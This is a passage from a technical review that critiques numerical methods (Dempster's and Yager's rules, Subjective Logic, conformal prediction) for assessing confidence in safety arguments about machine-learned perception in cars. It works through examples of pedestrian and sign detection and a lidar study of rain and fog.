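E1 and E2 don't conflict, so Yager's rule again matches Dempster's. Both rules are a poor choice for premises that G1 needs together, as in the engine software example. The product suits such premises but still gives 1 in the first column. The objection therefore applies to numerical methods in general, including Bayesian networks, and depends little on how a rule handles conflict.

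Some of the methods that Cheng and colleagues cite could record the gap. Cyra and Górski's method could do so in a warrant, and the Toulouse method in the mass it assigns to an inference. If the step from E1 and E2 to G1 has a mass of 0.8, full confidence in both premises gives (0.8, 0, 0.2) for G1. But a reviewer will choose 0.8 only after suspecting that something is missing, and this argument looks complete.

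A cautious default value does not solve the problem. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) attach an opinion to every inference, and in their example full belief in the evidence gives a belief of only 0.86 in the top goal. However, they set the belief in each inference to 0.95 by hand, so a step with a missing premise would get the same value as a sound one.

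Adding E3 to the argument has a much larger effect. If nobody has checked the labels, E3 gets (0, 0, 1). When the step needs all its premises, the belief in G1 then falls from 1 to 0, even though there is no new evidence about the detector.

### When the result is an upper bound

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the result of combining the evidence "can only be counted as an upper bound". In their example the result is 1, and that bound is true but uninformative because no belief can exceed 1.

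As an example with lower confidence, suppose E1, E2 and E3 are independent and each have a probability of 0.9. The probability that E1 and E2 both hold is 0.81, and the probability that all three hold is 0.729. The 0.81 is an upper bound on the probability that all the premises hold, because adding a premise can never raise it.

This bound assumes that the premises are independent. If careless data collection is the only thing that could make them false, and it would make all three false together, they all hold with probability 0.9. The product, 0.81, is then too low to be an upper bound. Without assuming independence, the safe upper bound is the probability of the weakest premise, which is 0.9 here.

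The figure is also not an upper bound on the probability that G1 is true. Cheng and colleagues write that "G1 does not hold without E3", but their analysis shows only that G1 cannot be inferred without E3. Suppose a pedestrian is 50 pixels wide, the label covers 45 of those pixels, and the predicted box matches the label. The enlarged box is 85.5 pixels wide and extends about 20 pixels beyond the label on each side, so it contains the whole pedestrian even though E3 is false for this image.

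G1 must be true if all four premises are true, and it may be true even if some are false. With independent premises at 0.9, its probability is therefore at least 0.729 and could be well above 0.81. Good road trials might also justify more confidence in G1 than this argument can. The combined figure limits the support this argument can give only if the calculation treats dependence between the premises correctly.

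### How much E1 assumes

Cheng and colleagues' version of E1 is that any relation between the detector's output and the image that holds throughout the training data also holds in operation. They describe this as an extremely strong condition, and chose it to keep the example simple.

Taken literally, E1 is impossible to satisfy in practice. The PVS version by Cheng and colleagues covers every function that assigns a box to an image. One such function assigns box A to every training image and a different box, B, to all other images. E1 then requires every operational image to get A as well, so every operational image must already be in the training set. PVS accepts the proof anyway because it checks only whether G1 follows from the premises, not whether anyone could satisfy them.

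The proof needs only a small part of E1: if the enlarged boxes cover every pedestrian in the training data, they also cover every pedestrian in operation. This could be true, but by assuming it the engineers assume most of what they want to show. E2 adds little, because the engineers chose the ratios of 1.9 and 1.2 to make it true for the boxes they measured.

The 30-pixel box from the earlier table shows how E1 could fail. Enlarging it around its centre by 1.9 makes it 57 pixels wide but leaves 6.5 pixels of the label uncovered. Covering the whole label would take a ratio of 2.33. If no training image produced such a poor box, the engineers would have had no reason to choose a larger ratio.

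### Weaker assumptions about the data

In a follow-up, Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, replace the measured ratios with a worst-case calculation. If the IoU never falls below t, enlarging a box by

(2 − t) / t

in both directions always covers the label. The worst case is a box like the 30-pixel one, which covers a share t of the label's width and lines up with one edge. For t = 0.5 the factor is 3, while the largest width ratio they measured for cars in simulated training images was 2.26. By the same formula, a height ratio of 1.2 is guaranteed to be enough only if the IoU never falls below about 0.91.

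Schuster and colleagues point out that their derivation does not assume the measured ratios carry over to new images. But engineers still have to know that the IoU stays above t on the road, which they can learn only from data. A missed pedestrian has no box, so no factor would help.

*Conformal prediction* replaces the claim that the boxes always cover the labels with a guarantee of how often they do. *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2022) applies it to pedestrian detection. In the basic method, engineers compare predicted boxes with labels on a separate set of calibration images and use the errors to set a margin. For example, with 999 calibration boxes and a target of 90%, they sort the errors for each of the four edges and take the 975th smallest as the margin for that edge. Each edge of a new box then falls outside its margin at most 2.5% of the time, so all four are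 within their margins at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the operational images to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no special order. This condition is much weaker than E1 read literally. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that the training images can come from a different source. They also use the calibration data to set the confidence threshold below which the system ignores a detection, so their method can limit the rate of missed objects as well as the errors in the boxes.

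Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested such margins on three driving datasets in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026). They allowed a 10% error rate for each edge, which guarantees only 60% coverage for whole boxes, and observed coverage between 69% and 75%. Coverage stayed in that range in one test that used a detector trained on a different dataset. However, they split the images at random into calibration and evaluation sets, so the test does not show what happens when images from the road differ from the calibration images.

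A safety case would need far more than 75% coverage, and higher coverage requires larger boxes. Even then, the guarantee is an average, so the detector could meet it while failing often on children if it did well on adults. The guarantee also applies to the labelled box, not the pedestrian, so the engineers still need E3.

### Are the labels correct?

E3 is hard to satisfy. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate four widely used datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. The table counts only errors on objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the annotators largely agreed on, as a percentage of the original labels:

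| Dataset | Missing labels | Misaligned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| KITTI | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| COCO | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 2.4% | 4.1% |

Cityscapes and KITTI are street-scene datasets. The figures do not give a failure rate for E3, because they cover all types of object and a misaligned label may be too large rather than too small. But E3 requires every label to be right, so a single unlabelled pedestrian makes it false.

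Missing labels can also hide the detector's mistakes. If neither the annotator nor the detector marks a pedestrian, a test against the labels records no error, and E2 still looks true. Rechecking the labels reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. From expert reviews of samples, Penquitt and colleagues estimated that the new annotations still missed 3.8% of objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

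An engineer could replace E3 with a claim about the share of pedestrians covered by their labels, and estimate that share from a sample. The conclusion would then also have to be about a share of pedestrians. This seems more honest than assigning a belief of 0.9 to the claim that every label is correct, which a quick check would probably disprove.

### Formal proof as a check

Checking the logic first, as Bloomfield and Rushby do within the framework of *Assurance 2.0* (2020), answers the objection. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of a developer who claims that it will take a model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of attack. The developer could have robust monitoring, emergency protocols and a process for revising the safety case, and still miss the deadline.

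A careful reviewer might have noticed E3 without a theorem prover. Formal proof has the advantage of not depending on the reviewer to notice it, provided that the formulas use different symbols for labels and pedestrians. Cheng and colleagues translated the claims into formulas by hand, and someone who used one symbol for both would have got a valid proof of the wrong argument.

Formal proof also can't show that G1 is the right goal. A box that covers a pedestrian in a flat image doesn't show how far away the pedestrian is, so a car could satisfy G1 for every pedestrian and still brake too late. Liao and colleagues illustrate this with two predictions for a truck ahead that have the same IoU, although one places the truck too far away.

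## Yager's rule in machine perception

The methods described so far combine evidence about claims in a safety argument. Two studies instead apply Yager's rule to the outputs of a learned perception system. One uses it to merge the effects of rain, fog and other conditions on a laser-based detector, and the other to merge the outputs of three parts of an image classifier. Neither study contains a safety case.

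### A detector in rain and fog

A car's laser sensor can work as designed and still fail to detect a cyclist in fog. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, under the name *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It requires developers to evaluate how the system responds to *triggering conditions*, which are specific conditions of a driving scenario that set off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.

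Patel and Jung (2025) analyse one such scenario in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*. A car is driving at 60 km/h on a two-lane country road in rain and patches of fog. Its LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, in which a deep learning model detects objects. The car is about to overtake a cyclist by moving into the other lane, where a truck is approaching at 70 km/h. If the model misplaces the cyclist or the truck, the car may hit them.

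The frame of discernment has four outcomes:

- The detector finds a cyclist.
- The detector finds a truck.
- The detector misses an object that is present.
- The detector reports an object that isn't there.

The outcomes in a frame must be mutually exclusive, but these are not, because the detector could find the cyclist and miss the truck at the same moment. They also omit the case where the detector mistakes a cyclist for a truck. A separate frame for each object would avoid the overlap.

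Patel and Jung list eleven sources of uncertainty, including rain intensity, fog density, wet roads, sensor performance, the quality of the model's training, and *reflection variability* (how unevenly surfaces return the laser light). Ten of the sources have three states each, such as low, medium and high for rain. The eleventh is detection accuracy, which is really a result rather than a source. A diagram shows how the sources depend on each other. For example, rain and fog make the road wet, and a wet road affects both the reflections and the sensor.

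Patel and Jung assign masses to the outcomes for each state of a source and scale each set to sum to 1. Heavier rain puts more mass on false alarms, and stronger scattering of the laser signal puts more on missed objects. They say the masses come from simulation data but give no formula, and they list subjectivity in assigning the masses as a limitation.

The study extends *Simulation-Based Performance Evaluation of 3D Object Detection Methods with Deep Learning* (Patel and Jung, 2025), which produced 547 simulated frames in 21 weather settings, or about 26 frames per setting. That dataset shows a highway, labels only cars and has no fog setting, so it can't have supplied the masses for cyclists, trucks or fog by itself.

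Patel and Jung chose Yager's rule because their sources conflict strongly. They wanted to keep the conflict in the result instead of normalising it away, so that the conflict would not favour any single outcome.

They plot the resulting belief and plausibility for cyclists and trucks without stating the values. For cyclists, plausibility exceeds belief under reflection variability and rain. For trucks, reflection variability and sensor performance do most to reduce confidence. The study does give numbers for the gap between plausibility and belief, which it uses to grade the sources:

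| Impact | Plausibility minus belief | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 or more | Rain intensity, sensor performance, surface type |
| Moderate | 0.2 to 0.5 | Wet road, noise in the data, training quality, distance to the object |
| Low | Below 0.2 | Fog density, signal scattering, reflection variability |

The cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the sources' own largest gaps, so about a quarter of the sources will count as "high impact" however good the detector is.

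The findings are also hard to reconcile. Reflection variability has a low impact in the table, although the text singles it out for both cyclists and trucks. A separate analysis of how much belief and plausibility vary ranks signal scattering and rain highest, but scattering is in the table's lowest group, as is fog, a triggering condition in the scenario. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the size of a gap differs from its variation, but an engineer would need to know which one to act on.

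### Whether rain is a source of evidence

Dempster's and Yager's rules both combine separate bodies of evidence about one question. Heavy rain changes how often the detector fails, but it isn't evidence about whether there is a cyclist ahead. A wet road isn't a source separate from the rain, since the study's own diagram shows that the rain made it wet. Patel and Jung use the diagram to set the masses, but Yager's rule then multiplies those masses as if the sources were independent.

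A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the detector's results in heavy rain are 40% cyclists, 40% trucks, 10% missed objects and 10% false alarms. If the road is soaked exactly when it rains heavily, its results on soaked roads are the same. Treating rain and the wet road as two sources gives:

| Outcome | Each source | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist found | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
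| Truck found | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Object missed | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| False alarm | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Whole frame | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

The conflict mass K is 0.66, although the two sources agree completely. Yager's rule turns this into a gap of 0.66 between plausibility and belief, which is enough to count as "high impact" even though the engineer knows the detector's error rates exactly. Dempster's rule is arguably worse for safety here, because it reduces the estimated share of missed objects from 10% to 3%. The first column gives the correct answer.

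In less extreme cases, the engineer needs the detector's results when both conditions hold. These results can't be calculated from those for each condition separately, so someone has to test the detector in rain on a wet road and count the errors.

The sources in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) are closer to what the rules assume. Several sensors report on the same object, and Dempster's rule combines their reports. A sensor that could not perceive the object has no effect on the result. These sensors still may not be fully independent, since fog could cause errors in several of them at once.

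Yager's rule can be unhelpful even when the sources are suitable. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) rejects it for identifying aircraft, on the ground that mass on the whole frame offers no useful insight for a decision. The car on the country road has a similar problem, because a real cyclist and a false alarm are both plausible when 0.66 of the mass is on the whole frame. The car could still treat high ignorance as a reason not to overtake.

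### What a SOTIF argument would need

Patel and Jung recommend detection algorithms that adapt to the weather, better noise reduction and more training data from extreme conditions. These recommendations are sensible, but an engineer could probably have made them without combining any masses. Patel and Jung acknowledge that their conclusions are sensitive to the initial assumptions and the choice of rule, and they leave the comparison with real-world data for later work.

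The study falls far short of a safety case. It describes a hazard but states no safety claim, required detection rate or acceptable level of risk, so the calculated beliefs have nothing to support. By comparison, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system for which Borg and colleagues combined a safety case in GSN with a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs while the system runs.

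The same two researchers later took an approach without belief functions. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026), the detector consists of four separately trained networks. It rejects a detection when a measure of uncertainty, such as the networks' disagreement about the object's position and size, exceeds a threshold. The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, for example to 1%. Patel and Jung choose the threshold on data from one condition, such as clear weather, and test it unchanged in another, such as rain.

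The test can show that the detector meets the target in the new condition, show that it doesn't, or be inconclusive. To show that the detector meets a 1% limit, the test needs at least 368 independent recordings, even if none contains an accepted wrong detection. Frames from the same drive don't count separately, because they show nearly the same scene. The validation set of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, has only 150 recordings, 24 of which show rain in daylight. That was too few recordings to show that any threshold met the 1% limit.

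An undecided test resembles a triple with high uncertainty, but engineers can calculate in advance the minimum number of further recordings a decision would need. They cannot calculate this from a mass of 0.66 on the whole frame.

### Training a classifier through each rule

In the second study, Yager's rule is part of the learned system itself. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, trains two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. One classifier combines evidence by Yager's rule and the other by Dempster's.

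In each classifier, a shared network called the *encoder* turns the image into a list of features. Three smaller parts, called *heads*, each convert those features into a non-negative amount of evidence for every class. If a head's evidence adds up to E, its masses are:

- for each class, the evidence for that class divided by E + 10
- for the whole frame, 10 / (E + 10).

A head with no evidence puts all its mass on the whole frame, and a head with E = 90 puts 0.1 there. The combination rule then merges the three heads' masses, and the combined mass on the whole frame is the classifier's measure of ignorance.

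To train such a network, a computer adjusts it using *gradients*, which are lists of derivatives that show how a small change in each number inside the network would affect the result. If a derivative is very large, a single image can change the network far too much.

Suppose one head puts mass p on "cat", another puts p on "dog", and each puts the remaining 1 − p on the whole frame. The conflict is K = p². The largest derivative is the rate at which the combined mass on "dog" grows when the first head gives a little mass to "dog". Under Yager's rule, this extra mass agrees with everything in the second head, so the derivative is p + (1 − p) = 1. Dempster's rule divides the same quantity by 1 − K:

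| Mass p | Conflict K | Largest derivative, Dempster's rule | Largest derivative, Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.26 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | about 4,999 | 1 |

If the first head in the last row moves just 0.0001 of its mass from "cat" to "dog", the combined belief in "dog" jumps from 0.50 to 0.67 under Dempster's rule, but only from 0.0001 to 0.0002 under Yager's. Dempster's rule showed the same instability when combining the two doctors' diagnoses.

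Sulc proves that no derivative under Yager's rule exceeds 1 in absolute value, however much the evidence conflicts. He concludes that the rule, which Yager proposed for handling contradictory evidence, is also the one needed for training.

The mathematics is right, but "requires" is too strong. The classifier was 94.26% accurate with Dempster's rule and 94.33% accurate with Yager's. The average conflict on the CIFAR-10 test images was only 0.022, which gives a factor 1 / (1 − K) of about 1.02. Conflict may be higher early in training, but the extreme values in the table are hard to reach, because a head's evidence would have to add up to about 100,000 for its mass on the whole frame to be only 0.0001.

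Sulc found that gradients from Dempster's rule were about seven times as large as those from Yager's (1.52 against 0.21) on 200 random pairs of mass functions. The average conflict within these pairs was 0.75, far higher than on the test images.

Sulc attributes the success of the Dempster version to a safeguard that stops 1 − K from falling below 10⁻⁸. This seems doubtful, because 1 − K can't be smaller than either source's ignorance, so the safeguard could take effect only if a head had collected about a billion units of evidence. He also capped the overall size of the gradients for every network, which would have limited any occasional spike.

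### Disputed and unfamiliar images

Sulc tested whether the ignorance signal is high for images that people are unsure about. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images, and their answers show which images are ambiguous. The classifiers were not trained on these answers. Sulc also gave the classifiers inputs from seven unfamiliar sources, including textures, handwritten digits and random noise.

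| Measure | Yager's rule | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average ignorance on the most disputed tenth of the images | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Rank correlation between ignorance and human disagreement | 0.278 | 0.263 |
| AUROC for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones | 0.860 | 0.912 |

AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

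An ambiguous image makes the heads disagree. Yager's rule adds this conflict to the ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it by normalization, which explains the ninefold difference in the first row. But the two classifiers rank the images almost equally well. Neither correlation is strong, their margins of error overlap, and the figures for human disagreement come from a single training run.

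Sulc argues that only Yager's signal can be read directly as an amount of ignorance. It is easier to see, but a value of 0.044 still means that less than 5% of the mass is uncommitted on the images that people dispute most. Sulc also notes that the training penalty on ignorance sets its overall level, so the number depends partly on a setting the developer chose. An engineer would have to calibrate either signal before using it.

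The results for language were similar. On 1,514 pairs of sentences, each judged by 100 people, the correlation between the ignorance computed with Yager's rule and human disagreement was 0.346. The entropy of ordinary class probabilities, a standard measure that doesn't need belief functions, correlated more strongly with disagreement, at 0.390.

Dempster's version did better than Yager's on unfamiliar inputs. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 29% of the other, compared with 34% for Yager's. This advantage is somewhat uncertain, because the AUROC of Yager's version had a standard deviation of 0.055 over five training runs, about as large as the gap between the two versions. An ensemble of five separately trained networks did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.954, but takes much more computation to run.

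The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule either, because Sulc trained the two versions separately and their heads may have learned to produce different masses. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, show how much differences in input can matter for maps that robots build from laser readings. In one experiment, the results for boundary sharpness ranged from a 12% advantage for belief functions to a 22% advantage for a Bayesian method, depending on the sensor parameters. After Berlenko and Krinkin matched the two methods' inputs, the differences were too small to change the robots' routes. Applying both rules to the same heads would be a similar check for Sulc's classifiers.

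The heads aren't separate bodies of evidence, because all three depend on the same encoder. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar animal as a cat, the heads will probably all output "cat". Either rule would then count the same mistake three times.

Sulc tried having the network learn how much to discount each head. When he fed one head corrupted features, its learned reliability was still 0.99995, so the discount had almost no effect. He suggests that disagreement between heads that share an encoder is too weak a signal, and that independent sources would be a fairer test.

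### Ignorance as evidence

An engineer can't use an ignorance of 0.044 about one image as the uncertainty u in the triple for a safety claim about the classifier. A classifier could have low ignorance on every image and still be wrong about many of them.

Yager's rule could be more useful in a monitor. When the ignorance it assigns to an image exceeds a threshold, the monitor would flag the image, and the car could slow down or rely on another sensor. The safety case would include a claim about the monitor, for instance that it flags at least 95% of the images on which the detector misses a pedestrian, with few enough false alarms for the car to remain usable. Tests of the monitor would support that claim. Engineers could also collect the flagged images to find out which conditions the training data cover poorly.

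*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also gives such monitoring a role after deployment. The system should keep checking that it fulfils its safety requirements and log any violation, because a violation would invalidate the safety case.

Sulc's figures wouldn't be enough to support the claim about the monitor, because AUROC measures how well a signal ranks inputs, while a monitor needs a fixed threshold that keeps working when conditions change. When Patel and Jung later applied a clear-weather threshold in rain, the AUROC of one uncertainty measure rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, but the average share of wrong detections among those the detector accepted nearly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.17. A safety case for a car would need tests of this kind on road images, at the threshold the car will use. Sulc's study has no vehicle, hazard or operating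 conditions, so it provides a possible component for a monitored system rather than evidence that any system is safe.

According to *CUBICS* (2026), run-time monitors typically report only whether a constraint has been violated, not a quantified confidence in the probability of failure. An ignorance score is a number, but it isn't a failure probability either. Turning a series of alarms into a revised confidence in a claim in the safety argument requires a further method, such as the one in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026).

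If engineers set the monitor's threshold from test data, the scale of the signal hardly matters, and Dempster's version may be the better choice because it has a higher AUROC. With either version, reporting K separately would let a developer distinguish an ambiguous image from one that provides little evidence.

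## Subjective Logic in safety arguments for learned components

Jøsang's Subjective Logic describes a claim by its belief, disbelief, uncertainty and *base rate* a, which is the probability of the claim before any evidence arrives. It also has several operators for merging opinions instead of a single rule. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich have applied it to machine-learned perception, first to arguments written before deployment and then to confidence that changes while the system runs.

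### From test counts to an opinion

An opinion (b, d, u, a) consists of belief, disbelief, uncertainty and a base rate. The expected probability of the claim is b + a·u, so the base rate is the fraction of the uncertainty that is added to the belief. For a claim that either holds or fails, the base rate is often set to 0.5, which gives the same probability as Smets's conversion.

If a test produces r successes and s failures, the opinion is

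- b = r / (r + s + W)
- d = s / (r + s + W)
- u = W / (r + s + W).

W is usually 2, which in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when a is 0.5. Suppose the stop-sign detector finds the sign in 90 of 98 unrelated test images and misses it in 8. The opinion is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), and the expected probability is 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.91. Each opinion also corresponds to a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the possible detection rates that gets narrower with more images.

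The 0.90 is a belief that the detector will find the next sign, not that it meets its requirement of 95%. The Beta distribution for these counts gives only about a 6% chance that the true rate is above 95%. An engineer who copied the triple into the goal "the detector meets the stop-sign requirement" would report strong support for a claim that is probably false. Several published examples come close to this mistake.

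### Five ways to merge two opinions

Subjective Logic includes Dempster's rule as an operator called *belief constraint fusion*. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, report Jøsang's view that the rule gives odd results when it is applied to the wrong situations. The rule suits sources that impose constraints, like the two friends who each veto a film.

For ordinary evidence from independent sources, Subjective Logic has *cumulative fusion*:

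- b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)
- u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂).

The formula for disbelief has the same form as the one for belief. The calculation converts both opinions back into counts and adds them. The test result (0.9, 0, 0.1) corresponds to 18 successes, and the field reports (0, 0.6, 0.4) correspond to 3 failures. Combining these counts gives a belief of 18/23, a disbelief of 3/23 and an uncertainty of 2/23.

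*Averaging fusion* takes the mean of the counts instead of their sum, and *weighted fusion* gives more weight to the more certain source. In their 2026 semantics for GSN arguments, Herd and colleagues recommend averaging fusion for dependent evidence and weighted fusion for evidence that differs in confidence. A fifth operator, *consensus and compromise fusion*, keeps the belief the sources share and turns contradictions into uncertainty.

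| Operator | Result for (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|
| Belief constraint fusion (Dempster's rule) | (0.78, 0.13, 0.09) |
| Cumulative fusion | (0.78, 0.13, 0.09) |
| Weighted fusion | (0.77, 0.09, 0.14) |
| Averaging fusion | (0.72, 0.12, 0.16) |
| Consensus and compromise fusion | (0.36, 0.06, 0.58) |

Yager's rule gives the same result as the last row because the sources have no belief in common. The two operators give different results when the sources partly agree. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector passes under the first four operators and fails under the fifth.

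The first two rows are identical because one source has no disbelief and the other has no belief, which makes 1 − K equal to u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂ and the two formulas the same. The formulas give different results when the sources agree. Two independent reports of (0.9, 0, 0.1) combine to a belief of 0.99 under Dempster's rule but 0.95 under cumulative fusion, because 36 successes and no failures give a belief of 36/38. If both reports are based on the same images, averaging fusion leaves the belief at 0.9.

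Cumulative fusion also avoids the conclusion that the patient certainly has a tumour. The two doctors' opinions have zero uncertainty, so the formula becomes 0/0, and Jøsang defines the result as a limit. With equal weights, this limit is the plain average, which gives the tumour a belief of only 0.01.

But cumulative fusion does not increase uncertainty when the evidence conflicts. Duan and colleagues used this operator, then called the consensus operator, for the X-ray scanner, where combining a proof with a failed test left an uncertainty of only 0.03. This is correct for counts, since 38 successes and 38 failures are good evidence for a rate of about a half. However, a proof and a failed test aren't samples from the same population, so their average doesn't describe either of them.

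### Templates for the steps of an argument

In 2017, Yuan and colleagues extended Duan's work from merging evidence to whole steps of an argument. Herd and colleagues report that Yuan's group defined templates for four types of step: single-premise, conjunctive, disjunctive and alternative. Fusion merges evidence about the same claim, while *multiplication* and *co-multiplication*, the counterparts of "and" and "or", combine opinions about different claims. Keeping these operations separate avoids the error in the engine software example.

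*Conditional deduction* then derives an opinion about a conclusion from an opinion about its premise. It also requires two opinions about the conclusion, one for the case where the premise holds and one for the case where it fails. These two opinions play much the same role as the direct and reverse rules in the Toulouse method.

Subjective Logic's multiplication operator is less cautious than simply multiplying the beliefs in the premises. Suppose the stop-sign claim needs both good test results and suitable test images, each rated (0.9, 0, 0.1) with a base rate of 0.5. The product of the beliefs is 0.81, which is the chance that the evidence supports both premises, but the operator returns (0.87, 0, 0.13). It preserves the product of the expected probabilities, 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and lowers the base rate of the result to 0.25. To satisfy both constraints, it moves into belief some of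 the mass in which one premise is supported and the other is unknown.

The order of the operators also matters. Yuan and colleagues apply deduction both before and after the multiplication in a conjunctive step, while Herd and colleagues apply it only afterwards. If both premises are certain, every inference is assigned the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05), and a failed premise makes the conclusion false, then the belief in the conclusion is about 0.89 with Yuan's order and 0.95 with Herd's. Neither order is wrong. An engineer who has separate doubts about each premise's relevance needs the extra deductions; otherwise, those deductions would count the same doubt twice.

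### What a recall score contributes

Herd and Burton apply the calculus to a traffic-sign classifier for a highway pilot, a function that drives the car and must hand control back to the driver when it detects a construction sign. They trained the classifier, a neural network, on a German set of traffic-sign images. It found 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test images, a *recall* (share of signs found) of 98%. These counts give a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004.

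They then ask how far anyone should trust that figure. Their answer is to discount the recall by opinions about other properties of the model and the data:

| Evidence included | Published lower bound for recall |
|---|---|
| Recall alone | 0.956 |
| Recall and calibration of the model | 0.94 |
| The same, if the data cover 99% of the specified conditions | 0.91 |
| The same, if the data cover 90% of the specified conditions | 0.70 |

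*Calibration* means that the classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. Herd and Burton conclude that engineers should assume a recall of at most 94% instead of 98%.

The first two rows are based on measurements, but they contain some errors. Herd and Burton describe the bounds as the lower ends of 95% intervals, but 0.956 is the lower end of the 99% interval for these counts. The 95% interval starts at about 0.962. They also give the calibration opinion an uncertainty of 0.0002, whereas their own formula gives 2/482, or about 0.004. Correcting the uncertainty would lower the second bound to about 0.93. Herd and Burton assumed the coverage figures in the last two rows to show how sensitive the result is.

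The uncertainty of an opinion is very sensitive to discounting. Discounting by a belief of 0.995 in the calibration doubles the uncertainty, as discarding half of the 480 images would. At 90% coverage, the opinion carries no more weight than one based on about 17 images. If a tenth of the conditions are missing from the data, an engineer has reason to worry about those conditions, but the 480 images are still as informative as before about the other nine tenths. Splitting the claim by condition would keep that information.

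The calibration step is also hard to justify. Herd and Burton argue that a badly calibrated model may misclassify signs and so distort the counts. But a misclassified sign is already counted as a miss. A model can classify 98% of signs correctly and be badly overconfident about each one without making its measured recall less trustworthy. Herd and Burton acknowledge that someone still has to check empirically whether the discounted intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty.

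### Safety contracts

A measured recall says nothing about what happens when the camera is dirty or the fog is thicker than the specification allows. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, deal with this by treating the argument as a contract: if certain assumptions hold, the system guarantees certain behaviour. They split the top claim into two:

- The *sufficiency claim* states that the system behaves safely when the assumptions hold.
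- The *resilience claim* states that it still behaves safely when they don't, for instance because a monitor detects the violation and switches the function off.

Conditional deduction combines these with an opinion about the assumptions. For ordinary probabilities it would be the law of total probability:

P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) × P(safe if they hold) + P(they fail) × P(safe if they fail).

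The example is again the recognition of construction signs, with slightly different counts:

| Claim | Source of the opinion | Opinion | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the camera and weather | Judged "very likely true with high confidence" | (0.874, 0.051, 0.075) | 0.911 |
| Sufficiency | 500 signs found, 10 missed | (0.977, 0.020, 0.004) | 0.979 |
| Resilience | No information | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
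| Top claim | Conditional deduction | (0.89, 0.018, 0.092) | 0.98 |

Only the sufficiency row contains data. Herd and colleagues assumed the other two inputs for the sake of the example.

The published 0.98 looks too high. Putting the other three expected probabilities into the law above gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.94. The difference comes from the base rate. Subjective Logic can derive the base rate of a conclusion by assuming that cases with no information turn out well as often as the conclusion does in general. Here that means solving

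a = 0.5 × (0.977 + 0.004a) + 0.5 × a,

which gives a = 0.98. Nearly all the uncertainty then counts in the claim's favour, although half of the equation describes a situation about which nobody knows anything. With a base rate of 0.5, the lower end of the 95% interval would drop from the published 0.896 to about 0.80. A reader who sees only the triple (0.89, 0.018, 0.092) can't tell which base rate is behind it.

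The wording of the sufficiency claim is a more basic problem. The claim requires the system to classify *each* construction sign correctly, but the system missed ten signs in the test. Taken literally, the claim is false, and a belief of 0.977 in it makes no sense. The number is fine as an estimate of how often the system succeeds, but then the claim should state a rate and the argument should explain why that rate is safe enough.

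The structure is still useful because the empty opinion on resilience clearly shows that nobody has yet argued about performance outside the specified conditions. Most arguments about learned components concentrate on performance within those conditions.

### One semantics for all the parts of a GSN diagram

Herd and colleagues (2026) propose assigning an opinion to every goal, item of evidence and assumption in a GSN diagram, and an operator to every relation between them. The operator is multiplication if a strategy divides a claim into parts, co-multiplication if it offers alternative mitigations, and one of the fusion operators if it adds redundant evidence for the same claim. Every arrow also gets a conditional deduction.

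An engineer can handle an assumption in two ways. One is to leave a goal conditional, as in "hazard 1 is controlled, given the assumption", and carry the condition up to the top of the argument. The other is to combine the goal with an opinion about the assumption and mark the assumption as used, so that nobody applies it again higher up.

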